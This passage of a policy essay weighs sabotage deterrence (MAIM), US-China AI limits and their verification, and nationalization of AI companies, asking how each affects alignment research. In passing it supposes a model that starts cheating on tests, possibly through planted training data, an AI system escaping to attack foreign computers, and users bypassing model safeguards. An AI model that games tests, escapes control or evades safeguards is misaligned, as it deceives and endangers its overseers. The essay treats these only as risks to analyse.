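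Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer to the objection that sabotage is hard to attribute. A government that expects somebody to wreck its project has a reason not to start it, even if it will never find out who was responsible. MAIM therefore doesn't require the victim to identify the attacker, as nuclear retaliation does, and the people planning the sabotage may even prefer to stay anonymous.

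Attribution still matters for the escalation ladder, in which mild sabotage serves as a warning. If a training run fails, engineers will first suspect a bug or faulty hardware. A warning works only if the rival realises that someone attacked it and knows who wants it to stop and why. The attacker could privately admit what it had done, but it would then lose the protection of anonymity. The victim might also blame the wrong country. Rendall and colleagues add that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that hidden cyberattacks had already compromised its systems, and so misjudge its chances.

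The original objection is therefore too strong. Anonymous sabotage can discourage a project, but it is a poor way to tell a rival which activities are off limits.

### Whether leaders would take the risk

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that leaders would order the attacks. Governments now see training an AI model as a normal business activity and a missile strike on a data centre as outrageous. MAIM requires them to see both very differently. Leaders would also have to be highly confident that a rival was about to dominate them. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists a version of this as a premise of the argument, which is that China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.

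Hendrycks and Khoja think that security officials will understand the danger. Intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI developers, and military cyber units already prepare attacks on rivals' technology. Attitudes can also change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They also reject the complaint that threats of sabotage are aggressive. In their view, a country that seeks total dominance has arguably committed an act of war, so threatening to disrupt its project is self-defence.

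This shows that plans for sabotage will probably exist, but armed forces draw up many plans that leaders never approve. The comparison with 1930 is also less reassuring than it looks, because governments came to fear nuclear war after the bombing of two cities demonstrated what the weapons could do. There may be no comparable demonstration of superintelligence while rivals still have time to stop it.

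A leader considering an attack would have to weigh the risk of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that, under the 2018 US nuclear posture review, the United States might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American policy as proof that vague threats work. But if that policy has protected the power grid, a similar threat could protect American data centres and make Chinese threats against them much less believable. The commenter who defends MAIM accepts that a state could protect its data centres this way, and calls it "effective hardening".

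A threat of sabotage would be more credible from a government that is losing the race than from one that is winning, because the losing government has less AI industry to lose if the victim retaliates with sabotage. Mueller compares this to a chess player giving up a rook for the opponent's queen. But the leading state would then have to threaten something worse than sabotage in return.

Leaders are most likely to approve quiet attacks that they can deny, but Kreps and colleagues cite Mueller's warning that attacks small enough to hide may do only limited damage. An attack large enough to end a project would be much easier to trace and would carry a serious risk of war. To defend MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja would have to show that some form of sabotage is powerful enough to stop recursion and safe enough for a cautious leader to order. Such an attack may become possible if AI makes hacking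 much more destructive, but AI will also help the defenders.

### When the prize is very large

Sabotage threats might also fail because superintelligence is simply worth too much. In a nuclear war, almost nothing a state could win would make up for its own destruction, so it does best by leaving its weapons alone. A state that built superintelligence might gain lasting dominance or enormous wealth, while failure might cost it only the project. The figures in the invented bid give the share of projects that rivals must be able to stop:

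required stopping rate = 1 − cost ÷ (chance of success × prize)

Suppose a bid has a cost of 100 and, if rivals don't stop it, an even chance of winning a prize worth 1,000. Rivals must then stop 80% of bids to remove the expected gain. If the prize is 10,000, they must stop 98%. If a government thinks the prize has no limit, a bid is worth making unless it is certain to fail. Rivals who believe the same are more willing to attack first, since a successful bid would cause them an equally large loss. Restraint then looks like the worst choice for both sides, and the arrangement has no stable equilibrium, a situation in which neither side would gain by changing course.

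Hendrycks and Khoja do not reply directly to this calculation. They say that comparisons with nuclear deterrence are generally unhelpful because the case for MAIM is based on features of AI, and that nuclear deterrence survived many strains on its assumptions. These points are reasonable, but the formula makes no assumptions about nuclear weapons.

Their earlier argument about loss of control is a better answer, because it makes the prize smaller. Suppose a finished superintelligence has a 40% chance of escaping control, with a loss of 1,000 to the country that built it. The average prize falls from 1,000 to 200, and the bid only breaks even, even without sabotage. Game theorists disagree about how much such fears help. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that shared dangers such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation,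 while *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a race in which deterrence fails because the loser has no credible way to strike back.

The objection therefore applies most strongly to governments that are confident they can control superintelligence, so reports of progress on alignment could weaken deterrence by making superintelligence look more attractive, even if the reports are wrong.

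Timing is another problem. Mazarr points out that a state which reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it may be able to prevent the attack. A project close to success therefore has a reason to speed up, and its rivals have a reason to strike before it succeeds. AI Frontiers describes how each side could come to consider attacking first because it expects to be attacked if it appears close to success.

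Hendrycks and Khoja want escalation ladders, talks and inspections to keep governments from reaching this point, and they argue that states would otherwise drift into sabotage without rules. Rules may be an improvement, but they would have to be in place before either side thought it was close to winning, and a country confident of winning has the least reason to agree to them. The argument that no stable arrangement is possible goes too far, because it assumes a nearly unlimited prize and governments that care little about losing control. But the replies do not remove the risk of a rush to attack near the end.

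### What failure would do to alignment research

If nobody believed the threats, they would make little difference to alignment researchers. The outcome could be worse if the threats failed to stop the race but frightened companies into changing how they work.

Wildeford and Delaney write that a threatened country could harden its data centres, promise massive retaliation and make it hard for an enemy to tell how far its projects have got. AI Frontiers predicts intense secrecy and counter-espionage, as in the Cold War, and perhaps false reports that make a project look less advanced than it is.

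Some critics of MAIM want to make American AI projects less vulnerable to attack, whereas MAIM requires mutual vulnerability. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its facilities, although he also wants it and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a secretive, heavily hardened race would cause panic. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), two of Rendall's co-authors see a danger in the transition to hardened projects, because if projects became resistant to hackers and covert agents, rivals could threaten them only with missiles.

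Hardening harms alignment research less than secrecy does. Mueller notes that a country pays for most defences in advance, and that duplicate facilities and tighter security make research less efficient. Some of that burden would fall on alignment teams, but hardening would also slow capability research, and a spare data centre would let alignment work resume after an attack. Outside experts can still visit a hardened building and test the models inside it.

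Secrecy would keep many of those experts out. Much of the information they need would also help a saboteur. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development helps the public judge how close the company is to recursion, but it would also help a foreign government decide when to attack. A company that feared sabotage would have good reason to stop publishing such figures. It might also refuse to let outsiders study its models for weeks, as METR did at Anthropic, or it might redact more of their findings. If the loss of outside criticism lowered the usable fraction of alignment work from 0.5 to 0.4, the invented baseline of 60,000 useful hours would fall to 48,000. The greater danger is that a company would wrongly conclude its model was safe, and nobody outside would be able to notice the mistake.

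Covert sabotage could damage the research even if it never delayed a project. Suppose a model that has behaved well for months begins to cheat on tests. Researchers would normally look for the cause in its training, and what they found might help them prevent the same fault in later models. If foreign agencies were known to tamper with training data, the researchers would also have to consider whether someone had planted the behaviour. They might spend weeks looking for a nonexistent intruder, or blame sabotage for a fault their own methods had caused.

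## The case for limits agreed between the United States and China

An agreement could give alignment researchers extra months without making them worry that a foreign agency had tampered with their data. If the United States and China both promised to stay below some level of AI capability, and each could verify that the other was complying, neither would need to keep saboteurs ready. Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes something more modest, in which the two governments would leave each other's AI projects alone but would not limit AI itself. MIRI goes much further than a capability limit and wants the governments to be able to stop frontier development altogether.

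### Restraint without a ceiling

Mazarr doubts that either country will suddenly leap ahead. He expects a growing number of separate dangers instead, such as a terrorist who designs a pathogen with AI or an AI system that causes harm on its own. Few of these would come from the other great power, so attacking its data centres would not help. He calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium, and it has four parts:

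- **Restraint and reassurance.** Each country formally commits not to attack the other's AI projects. Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for promises to work alone, but thinks they could support further steps, such as cooperation against AI-assisted bioterrorism. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others.
- **Intelligence and awareness.** The United States learns as much as it can about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and builds systems to detect misuse and loss of control. Mazarr expects this to matter more than intelligence on rival armed forces.
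- **Continued investment.** The United States keeps developing and applying AI so that it never falls far behind, partly because a country in that position might do something desperate.
- **Resilience.** This is the centrepiece. Besides protecting data centres, Mazarr wants much better cybersecurity, preparation for disasters and broad work on AI alignment and control. A country that can absorb an attack and retaliate has less reason to fear one.

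The plan would spare alignment teams some of the secrecy and disruption that sabotage threats could cause. But it would not add many months to the alignment window, because both countries would keep improving their models. The plan also depends on AI arriving gradually. Mazarr accepts that a single profound threshold could change how governments behave, and intelligence recursion is an obvious candidate.

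### A halt that governments prepare in advance

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares four futures. In "Light-Touch", private companies develop AI with little government intervention, much as they do now. In the "US National Project", the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. "Threat of Sabotage" resembles MAIM. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, and at some point use them. MIRI rates each future on four dangers, including "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a stable global dictatorship.

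| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The first column best explains MIRI's preference. MIRI thinks that losing control is the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and the halt is the only future for which it rates that danger low. It sees some merit in sabotage threats, which could slow AI with little cooperation, but it worries about escalation and doubts that the arrangement would be stable.

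These ratings are MIRI's own judgments, and the low rating for war seems to assume that countries comply. A government that suspected its rival of cheating on a halt might consider the same attacks as it would under MAIM. MIRI admits that a halt would be hard to achieve, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. A halt might have to last for decades.

The off switch is easier to defend than the halt, because a government can want the ability to stop without having decided to stop. It could also suit people who hope to use AI for alignment research, since governments could wait to use the switch until AI was able to help with that research.

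### What inspectors would have to check

Nuclear inspectors have had instruments that could identify a banned missile, but no instrument can identify a dangerous AI model. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Researchers are developing methods to explain what happens inside AI models, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. An agreement would therefore have to rely heavily on limiting the resources a developer needs to make a model.

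Chips are the easiest part to check. Few factories can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and later confirm that it was in a declared data centre. Chips sold before the agreement and undeclared factories would be harder to check.

Electricity use provides a second check. Suppose each chip, with its share of the cooling, needs 1.5 kilowatts. A site drawing 300 megawatts could then run about 200,000 chips, and an owner who had declared only 100,000 would have to account for the difference. But 10,000 hidden chips would need only 15 megawatts, which might go unnoticed within the power use of a large industrial plant.

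Inspectors could check declared training runs using the copies of a model that developers save during training. They would pick a short stretch of training at random, repeat it from one saved copy and see whether the result matched the next saved copy. If a company had falsified 5% of the stretches, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of including at least one falsified stretch. The inspectors would need access to the model and its training data, which companies guard closely. To protect both, the check could run on a sealed machine inside the company's building that reports only whether the copies match. These checks would not detect a training run on undeclared chips.

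Compliance is hardest to check for automated research, which can use the same models and buildings as ordinary customer services. Inspectors would need the AI agents' instructions and results, and records showing who chose each experiment. Even a rule that people must approve every experiment could become meaningless, because managers could approve experiments in bulk without reading them.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

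Official contact has so far produced talks and a way to report emergencies. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). In May they agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. Former officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) thought such talks would also give Washington useful insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities.

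Officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September, shortly before the Washington summit, as eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reported. The White House announced the results on 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists a regular dialogue, with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

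The dialogue's name is misleading because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. The name does not show that the two governments are negotiating about AI far more capable than humans. Beijing's announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses the term "artificial intelligence".

In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to the same article, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He was blunter in Shenzhen on 19 November, when he told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management,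 but that the United States would not allow rules that stifled it, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention a military pledge. Neither account mentions the round of dialogue due by November. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

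None of this limits how capable AI may become. The incident channel could still help if an AI system escaped and began attacking computers abroad, because a quick warning might stop the other country from thinking the attack was deliberate.

### Whether a limit could last

A country that signed a limit might cheat, and the danger depends on how long a secret project would take. Suppose inspectors have a 15% chance each month of discovering one. If the project needs a year to produce dangerous AI, they have an 86% chance of finding it in time. If it needs three months, the chance falls to 39%. This is a problem for alignment research because a limit high enough to allow very useful AI assistants also means a cheating country needs less further progress to reach dangerous AI.

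Supporters of an agreement can reply that governments could respond before their inspectors had proof of a violation. If a country refused to open a suspicious site, the refusal would itself be a warning, and its rival could suspend the agreement or threaten sabotage. An agreement might therefore need something like MAIM to enforce it, although inspectors would make the threats more credible.

Many Americans would worry more about losing their lead, because under a fixed ceiling China could catch up while American companies waited. Bessent argued in November that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for US companies to stay ahead. Three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. American accusations that Chinese developers copy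 US models also make it harder for the two countries to trust each other.

But a lead gives a country only a little time for caution. If the United States is six months ahead, it can spend at most six months on alignment before China catches up. If both countries obeyed a two-year limit, each would have two years. The risk is that the agreement collapses after China has caught up, which would leave the United States with no lead. A government that expected an early collapse would be sensible to refuse the agreement.

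Diplomacy may also be too slow. Fujimoto and Benz cite an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who point out that nuclear weapons developed over decades, while AI could change greatly during a single negotiation. Private companies also lead AI development, so governments would be bargaining over technology they do not run. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, and that countries could begin with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without setting limits. The 2026 talks fit that description. Even established arms control is fragile, since New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

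MIRI proposes preparing the off switch before anyone agrees to use it. Governments could start registering chips and training inspectors now, which would leave less to negotiate in an emergency. This would shorten the delay, but each side would still have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres before it was convinced it needed a limit.

Better algorithms pose a harder problem for any limit based on chips. Suppose dangerous training takes 100,000 chips when the agreement begins. If computing needs kept halving every eight months, about 1,600 chips would be enough four years later. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the electricity needed would fall from 150 megawatts to less than 2.5, and monitoring electricity use would become almost useless. Negotiators could lower the permitted number of chips each year, but the rules would eventually cover ordinary businesses and universities. They could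 also restrict research into better algorithms. This would delay the problem, but inspectors would then have to check what researchers were studying as well as how many chips they had.

### Whether alignment research could continue

Mazarr's plan would not restrict AI-assisted alignment research, because it restricts almost no AI research. MIRI's halt would cover the development and deployment of frontier systems, so it could take away the models that alignment researchers most want to use. A limit meant to protect their work would need an explicit provision for it. For example, it could let researchers freely use an approved list of existing models, while requiring permission to train anything stronger.

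Inspectors would then have to tell alignment research from capability research, and they could do this better by measuring effects than by guessing at motives. They could compare two small models, one trained with a new alignment method and one without it. A method that made the model more honest without making it better at programming would pass. Some methods would improve both, so the agreement would need to tolerate small gains. But if 20 approved methods each raised a model's score by 2% and the gains compounded, the total rise would be nearly 50%. A method could also look harmless in a small model but make a large one much more capable.

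Inspectors would not need to read every record to come across forbidden work. Suppose the invented project from earlier, which does 100,000 hours of AI research a month, secretly uses 1,000 of those hours to build a stronger model. Inspectors who read a random 1% of the records would see ten hours of the forbidden work on average. They would very likely see some evidence, but they might not recognise it. For example, a record of an agent making training code run faster could come from permitted or forbidden research.

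The two countries could make recognition easier by running some alignment research together in a shared data centre, where scientists from both sides would choose the experiments. Each government would learn the purpose of the work from the people doing it, but would also have to let the other see some of its models. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described is a much smaller step in that direction. It could at least show each side how the other decides that a model is dangerous, and they would have to agree on how to decide that before they could agree on a ceiling.

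## The case for and against government takeover of AI companies

Governments can negotiate limits on AI, but private companies build it, and some writers think the US government should take over those companies. A takeover would also change who decides how much AI research labour goes to alignment, which is currently up to each company.

People use the word "nationalization" for several quite different arrangements:

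| Form | Who owns the company | How the government gets its way |
|---|---|---|
| Full ownership | The state | Officials run the company or appoint its managers |
| State-led project | Often still private shareholders | Companies merge their research under a government command |
| Partial equity | The state and private shareholders | Votes or board seats, if its shares carry them |
| Soft nationalization | Private shareholders | Contracts, reviews, export rules and similar powers |

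A government can own part of an AI company without controlling it, or control it without owning any of it. A large shareholding without votes would bring in dividends but give the government no say over research. If companies needed its permission to train a model, the government could have considerable control without owning any shares. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also mentions the possibility of the government setting up its own independent project. That project would have to compete with the companies for researchers and chips.

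### The forecast of a single government project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In one of them, *The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected officials to be slow at first, as they had been with the atomic bomb and Covid, and then to act all at once, perhaps after AI had hacked critical systems or helped a novice make a bioweapon. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

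Aschenbrenner did not think this required full ownership. He compared the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggested a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the cloud providers that supply their computing power. He mainly described what he expected to happen, but he also argued that no other option was sane.

Part of the forecast has come true. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. The Pentagon clashed with the company over military uses of its models. In June the government caused two of the most capable American models to be unavailable worldwide for 18 days, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. But the companies have not merged, and OpenAI and Anthropic both filed that month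 to sell shares to the public.

Mythos was close to the kind of demonstration Aschenbrenner expected to set off a government project, but Washington responded with a voluntary 30-day review of new models. This is some evidence that officials will tolerate private control for longer than he thought, though his deadline has not passed and he may still be right.

*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* disputes the idea that military importance leads to state control. Every tank depends on electricity, but the US government never ran a Manhattan Project for electricity, and it buys steel and computers from private companies. The comparison works if AI spreads through the economy as those technologies did, but it is weaker if a lead of a few months in AI could decide a war, as Aschenbrenner believes, since a small lead in steel has never done so.

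In Aschenbrenner's project, a government command would make the hardest decisions about alignment. He imagines its leaders getting ambiguous safety results and wondering whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as they learn that China has stolen the model weights. He admits that a government might handle this badly. He does not say how much of the project's AI labour should go to alignment.

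### Protection against theft

A company that delays a dangerous model gains little if a spy can copy its weights and run them abroad without precautions. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI lab. Aschenbrenner doubts that a private company could keep out a foreign state that made theft its top priority. He thinks doing so would require strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and government protection of data centres.

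Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND report which found that stopping such theft may be impossible without government help. But a government can help a company, or force it to accept protection, without owning it. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, propose a middle course of this kind, in which the U.S. government treats the labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than leaving it to the companies as a business decision.

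This middle course answers most of the argument from theft. By itself, it would leave each company in charge of its research, including the share that goes to alignment. A company with better security could also be more patient, since its lead would be harder to steal.

### An end to racing between companies

Racing between American companies is a better reason for a merger. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and six months ahead of China. It can pause for only two months before the rival catches up, while a merged project could pause for six. At the invented baseline of 5,000 useful alignment hours a month, the four extra months would add 20,000 hours.

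The safety gain from a government project's lead depends on whether its leaders choose to use the extra time for safety work. Aschenbrenner wants them to be able to "spend some of our lead" on safety, but he also wants them to beat China, and a general who has promised the president victory may not want to pause development for six months.

A merger could also shrink the lead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that other states might see a national project as a threat and respond by racing and taking less care over safety. If China sped up enough to cut the lead to two months, the merger in the example would have gained no time. The paper instead proposes a US-led partnership between allied governments and private companies, which might alarm fewer countries, though it would probably still alarm China.

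### Public ownership

Other supporters of a takeover care less about China. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders argue for full public ownership if the companies fail. They say the companies' products are useful even if they never make enough money for investors. They propose that the government turn the companies' research arms into national laboratories under congressional oversight, and that local or regional bodies could run the data centres like water or electricity utilities.

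Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise argues that a public bailout should mean nationalization. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for taking control without paying the owners. He calls control of AI a question of sovereignty and sees the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law on directing industry for national defence, as a way to take it. He finds it intolerable that a few executives he considers untrustworthy control a technology that some of their own researchers think could kill everyone.

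Public owners could slow the development of dangerous AI. Schneier and Sanders want to end the "dueling training runs" of rival companies and to limit training resources according to public costs and benefits. Fewer large training runs would lengthen the alignment window. But Schneier and Sanders don't discuss how much AI research labour would go to alignment, which Congress and the laboratories' managers would presumably decide. They also call the goal of replacing humans with AGI "fanciful", and a government that agreed with them would have little reason to pay for research on controlling superintelligence.

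Democratic control also depends on who is in office. A commenter on Schneier's blog objected that the current administration would use the companies for authoritarian control rather than the public good. Confiscation has the same problem, because a law strong enough to take AI away from its owners would give a lot of power to whichever president used it.

### Who would decide inside a government project

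Hastings-Woodhouse addresses most directly who would control the research. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralize AI development, but asks how to make a single government project safer if it happens. She wants Congress to create a board of technical experts with binding authority over important decisions, such as whether to train a new model or give an AI system wider permissions. She would also let both technical staff and leaders trigger an emergency pause.

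The project would also need what she calls an automated research plan. The board would approve limits on what AI systems could do on their own, and human oversight would increase as AI sped up the research. The project would also prepare research agendas that use AI labour to improve safety as well as capabilities. She suggests giving each approach to alignment its own team, because nobody knows which will work. Separate teams would also preserve some of the variety of research that a merger might otherwise lose.

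Her plan depends on the board learning about problems early. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed one of a list of worrying capabilities, and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. In 2025, OpenAI's rules for testing models used a factor of two, Anthropic's used four and Google DeepMind's used six. Over a 64-fold increase, OpenAI's rule would produce six reports, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two. A merged project would have to choose one rule, and the strictest would give the board the most chances to stop.

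A board like this could probably block a training run more easily than it could move AI labour into alignment. If the project's managers kept assigning 98% of the labour to capabilities, a veto would give alignment researchers more time but still only 2% of the labour. The research agendas would therefore need a guaranteed amount of computing power to have much effect.

### Shares in the companies

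Partial government ownership would leave the companies running their own research, at least at first. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks which kinds of public ownership would spread AI's profits and which would strengthen oversight. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, which aims to do both, would give a public fund half the stock of the largest AI companies, with votes and board seats. He says the government could use those votes and seats to block harmful decisions. President Trump has talked about a "partnership" with the companies, mainly as a way to share the money, according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*.

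A public shareholder with half the votes could press a company to raise the share of its AI labour spent on alignment from 10% to 20%. A public stake that only paid dividends might make matters worse, because if every household received a share of AI profits, voters would have a reason to dislike anything that delayed the next product.

In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend government stakes in companies for their civic benefits. Klaassen (2026) is more suspicious in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*. She counts 40 companies in which the federal government holds shares and describes the stakes as bids for control with no exit strategy. The Trump administration has used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. A government with similar influence over an AI company could protect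 the company's alignment team from cuts, or it could move the team's chips to a more popular project.

### Control without ownership

The soft-nationalization thesis holds that governments will add powers over AI companies step by step as their worries grow and seize a company only as a last resort. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, gave Fast Company part of the reasoning in June 2026. He doubts that the government would buy the leading companies, because they are now so expensive and because buying them would probably damage what it was trying to control (Ufberg, *What AI nationalization could really look like*). Procurement rules, military contracts and export controls are cheaper. He is more open to a fund that gives the public some of the profits.

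Hammond's point about the cost of a takeover is weaker than his point about the damage it would do. The government could avoid the cost by confiscating the companies, as Ackerman wants, or by waiting for a crash, as Schneier and Sanders suggest. Either way, it would still have to keep the researchers working and the models improving.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, which covers events up to June 2026, sets out how the steps might follow one another:

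1. The government gains visibility through reports, model tests and information about large groups of chips.
2. It makes some training runs or releases depend on its permission.
3. It brings companies into military and intelligence work, with classified projects and a say over how they use their computing capacity.
4. It considers a seizure if these powers fail or a crisis occurs.

Four kinds of event could speed up a government takeover. A model might cross a widely recognised danger threshold, or officials might learn too late about a major training run. The armed forces might come to depend on AI and demand guaranteed access. China might make a breakthrough that seemed to threaten the American lead. Without such a shock, The Cairo Review expects AI companies to end up much like defence contractors, privately owned but closely tied to the state.

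The events of 2026 fit this account better than Aschenbrenner's, but it is less convincing if AI progress becomes very fast. A government that adds one power a year could not keep up with intelligence recursion, and officials who thought superintelligence was months away might decide that the price and legal trouble of a takeover didn't matter.

The Cairo Review does not discuss how soft nationalization would affect alignment's share of AI labour, but the effects would probably differ from step to step. The visibility step would let officials see the share but not change it. The permission step would give them more influence. The AI strategist Charles Jennings wants experts to review models before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, while companies keep their technology. If reviewers demanded good evidence that a model was aligned, a company would have a commercial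 reason to devote more AI labour to producing that evidence.

Reviewers might ask for something other than alignment work, though. The government's dispute with Anthropic in June was about whether users could bypass the safeguards on its Fable 5 model. Preventing such bypasses may do little to stop a model from pursuing its own aims, and the work could take staff and chips away from alignment research. A review before public release would also miss the risks from models that a company uses only for its own research.

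### The case against state control

Adam Thierer argues against every form of government ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He thinks that people discover which ideas work through competition, that officials would replace it with political favour, and that the United States would lose the advantage that made it a technological leader. He prefers broad taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

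His most useful example for alignment is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled American airline routes and prices. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter asked to help fix it, found that the board had become so protective of the airlines that abolishing it was the only effective remedy. A government that had spent trillions of dollars on one AI project might become just as protective, since the careers of the officials deciding whether to pause it would depend on its success.

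Thierer does not address alignment research, and his position would leave companies to decide how much of it to do. Competition has some advantages, since several companies can try different methods and the others need not repeat one company's mistake. But alignment research is harder to judge than a product, so the market may be a poor way to determine how much is enough.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, is more worried about political power. In June 2026 he warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. He feared that a central government AI could rewrite history, conduct mass surveillance of Americans and make access to services depend on approved behaviour. In the statement Ma reports, he does not discuss who should direct alignment research. Progress on alignment would not remove his worry, because an AI that reliably obeyed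 its owner would be more useful to an oppressive government.

Aschenbrenner answers that the US government could already seize power with its armed forces, but courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have prevented it for centuries. No comparable institutions restrain the head of an AI company. But he also notes that the head of an AI company could stage a coup without employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president could do the same if AI had replaced soldiers and officials, since fewer people would be left to refuse an illegal order. Putting AI under government control would be much safer if Congress and the courts could stop its use without relying on the president's cooperation.

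### How Beijing controls its companies

Americans debating takeover often assume that China could seize its AI companies overnight. An article in the Cairo Review considers this partly true but mostly misleading. Beijing has less need to own private companies because it has so many ways to influence them, which the article calls "state steering". It can require companies to register their models, and it can review their cybersecurity, direct state purchases towards them and control their access to publicly funded computing power.

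Beijing also has reasons to be careful. Its best AI companies depend on talented engineers, commercial customers and open research, and a clumsy takeover could drive the engineers away. In its policy documents, Beijing emphasises better pay, access to computing power and support for private firms. It might act more harshly if an important company resisted official guidance, if AI caused a serious incident, or if war over Taiwan seemed close. It might also do so if American progress passed a dangerous threshold or if companies used foreign data centres beyond its control. Even then, it would probably begin with tighter licensing and a larger role for the Communist Party inside the company.

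China therefore risks controlling its AI companies so heavily that they fall behind, while the United States risks leaving its companies alone until a crisis and then improvising. Contrary to the usual picture, American labs appear to have closer military ties than Chinese ones. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency. Each government may see the other's growing control over AI companies as preparation for war, and American plans to protect or merge the labs could strengthen that impression in Beijing.

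The article does not cover how China would divide AI labour between alignment and other research. Beijing could shift more of it to alignment without taking over a company, by reserving some state-funded chips for that work. Chinese officials speak of "safe, reliable, controllable" AI, and in military AI the phrase means that the state has final authority. Officials could meet that requirement by tightening their control over companies and users, without funding research into whether the models themselves can be trusted.

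## What Washington and Beijing believe about superintelligence

A government may tighten its control of AI companies because it worries about spies, jobs or dissent. It would need a stronger reason, such as a belief that superintelligence is close, to sabotage a nuclear-armed rival's data centres or give up its own hard-won lead.

### The beliefs behind an attack

Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sets out the beliefs that would lead China to attack American AI projects in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). China is his example, but the reasoning could apply to other rivals. Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because it has little hope of competing in AI.

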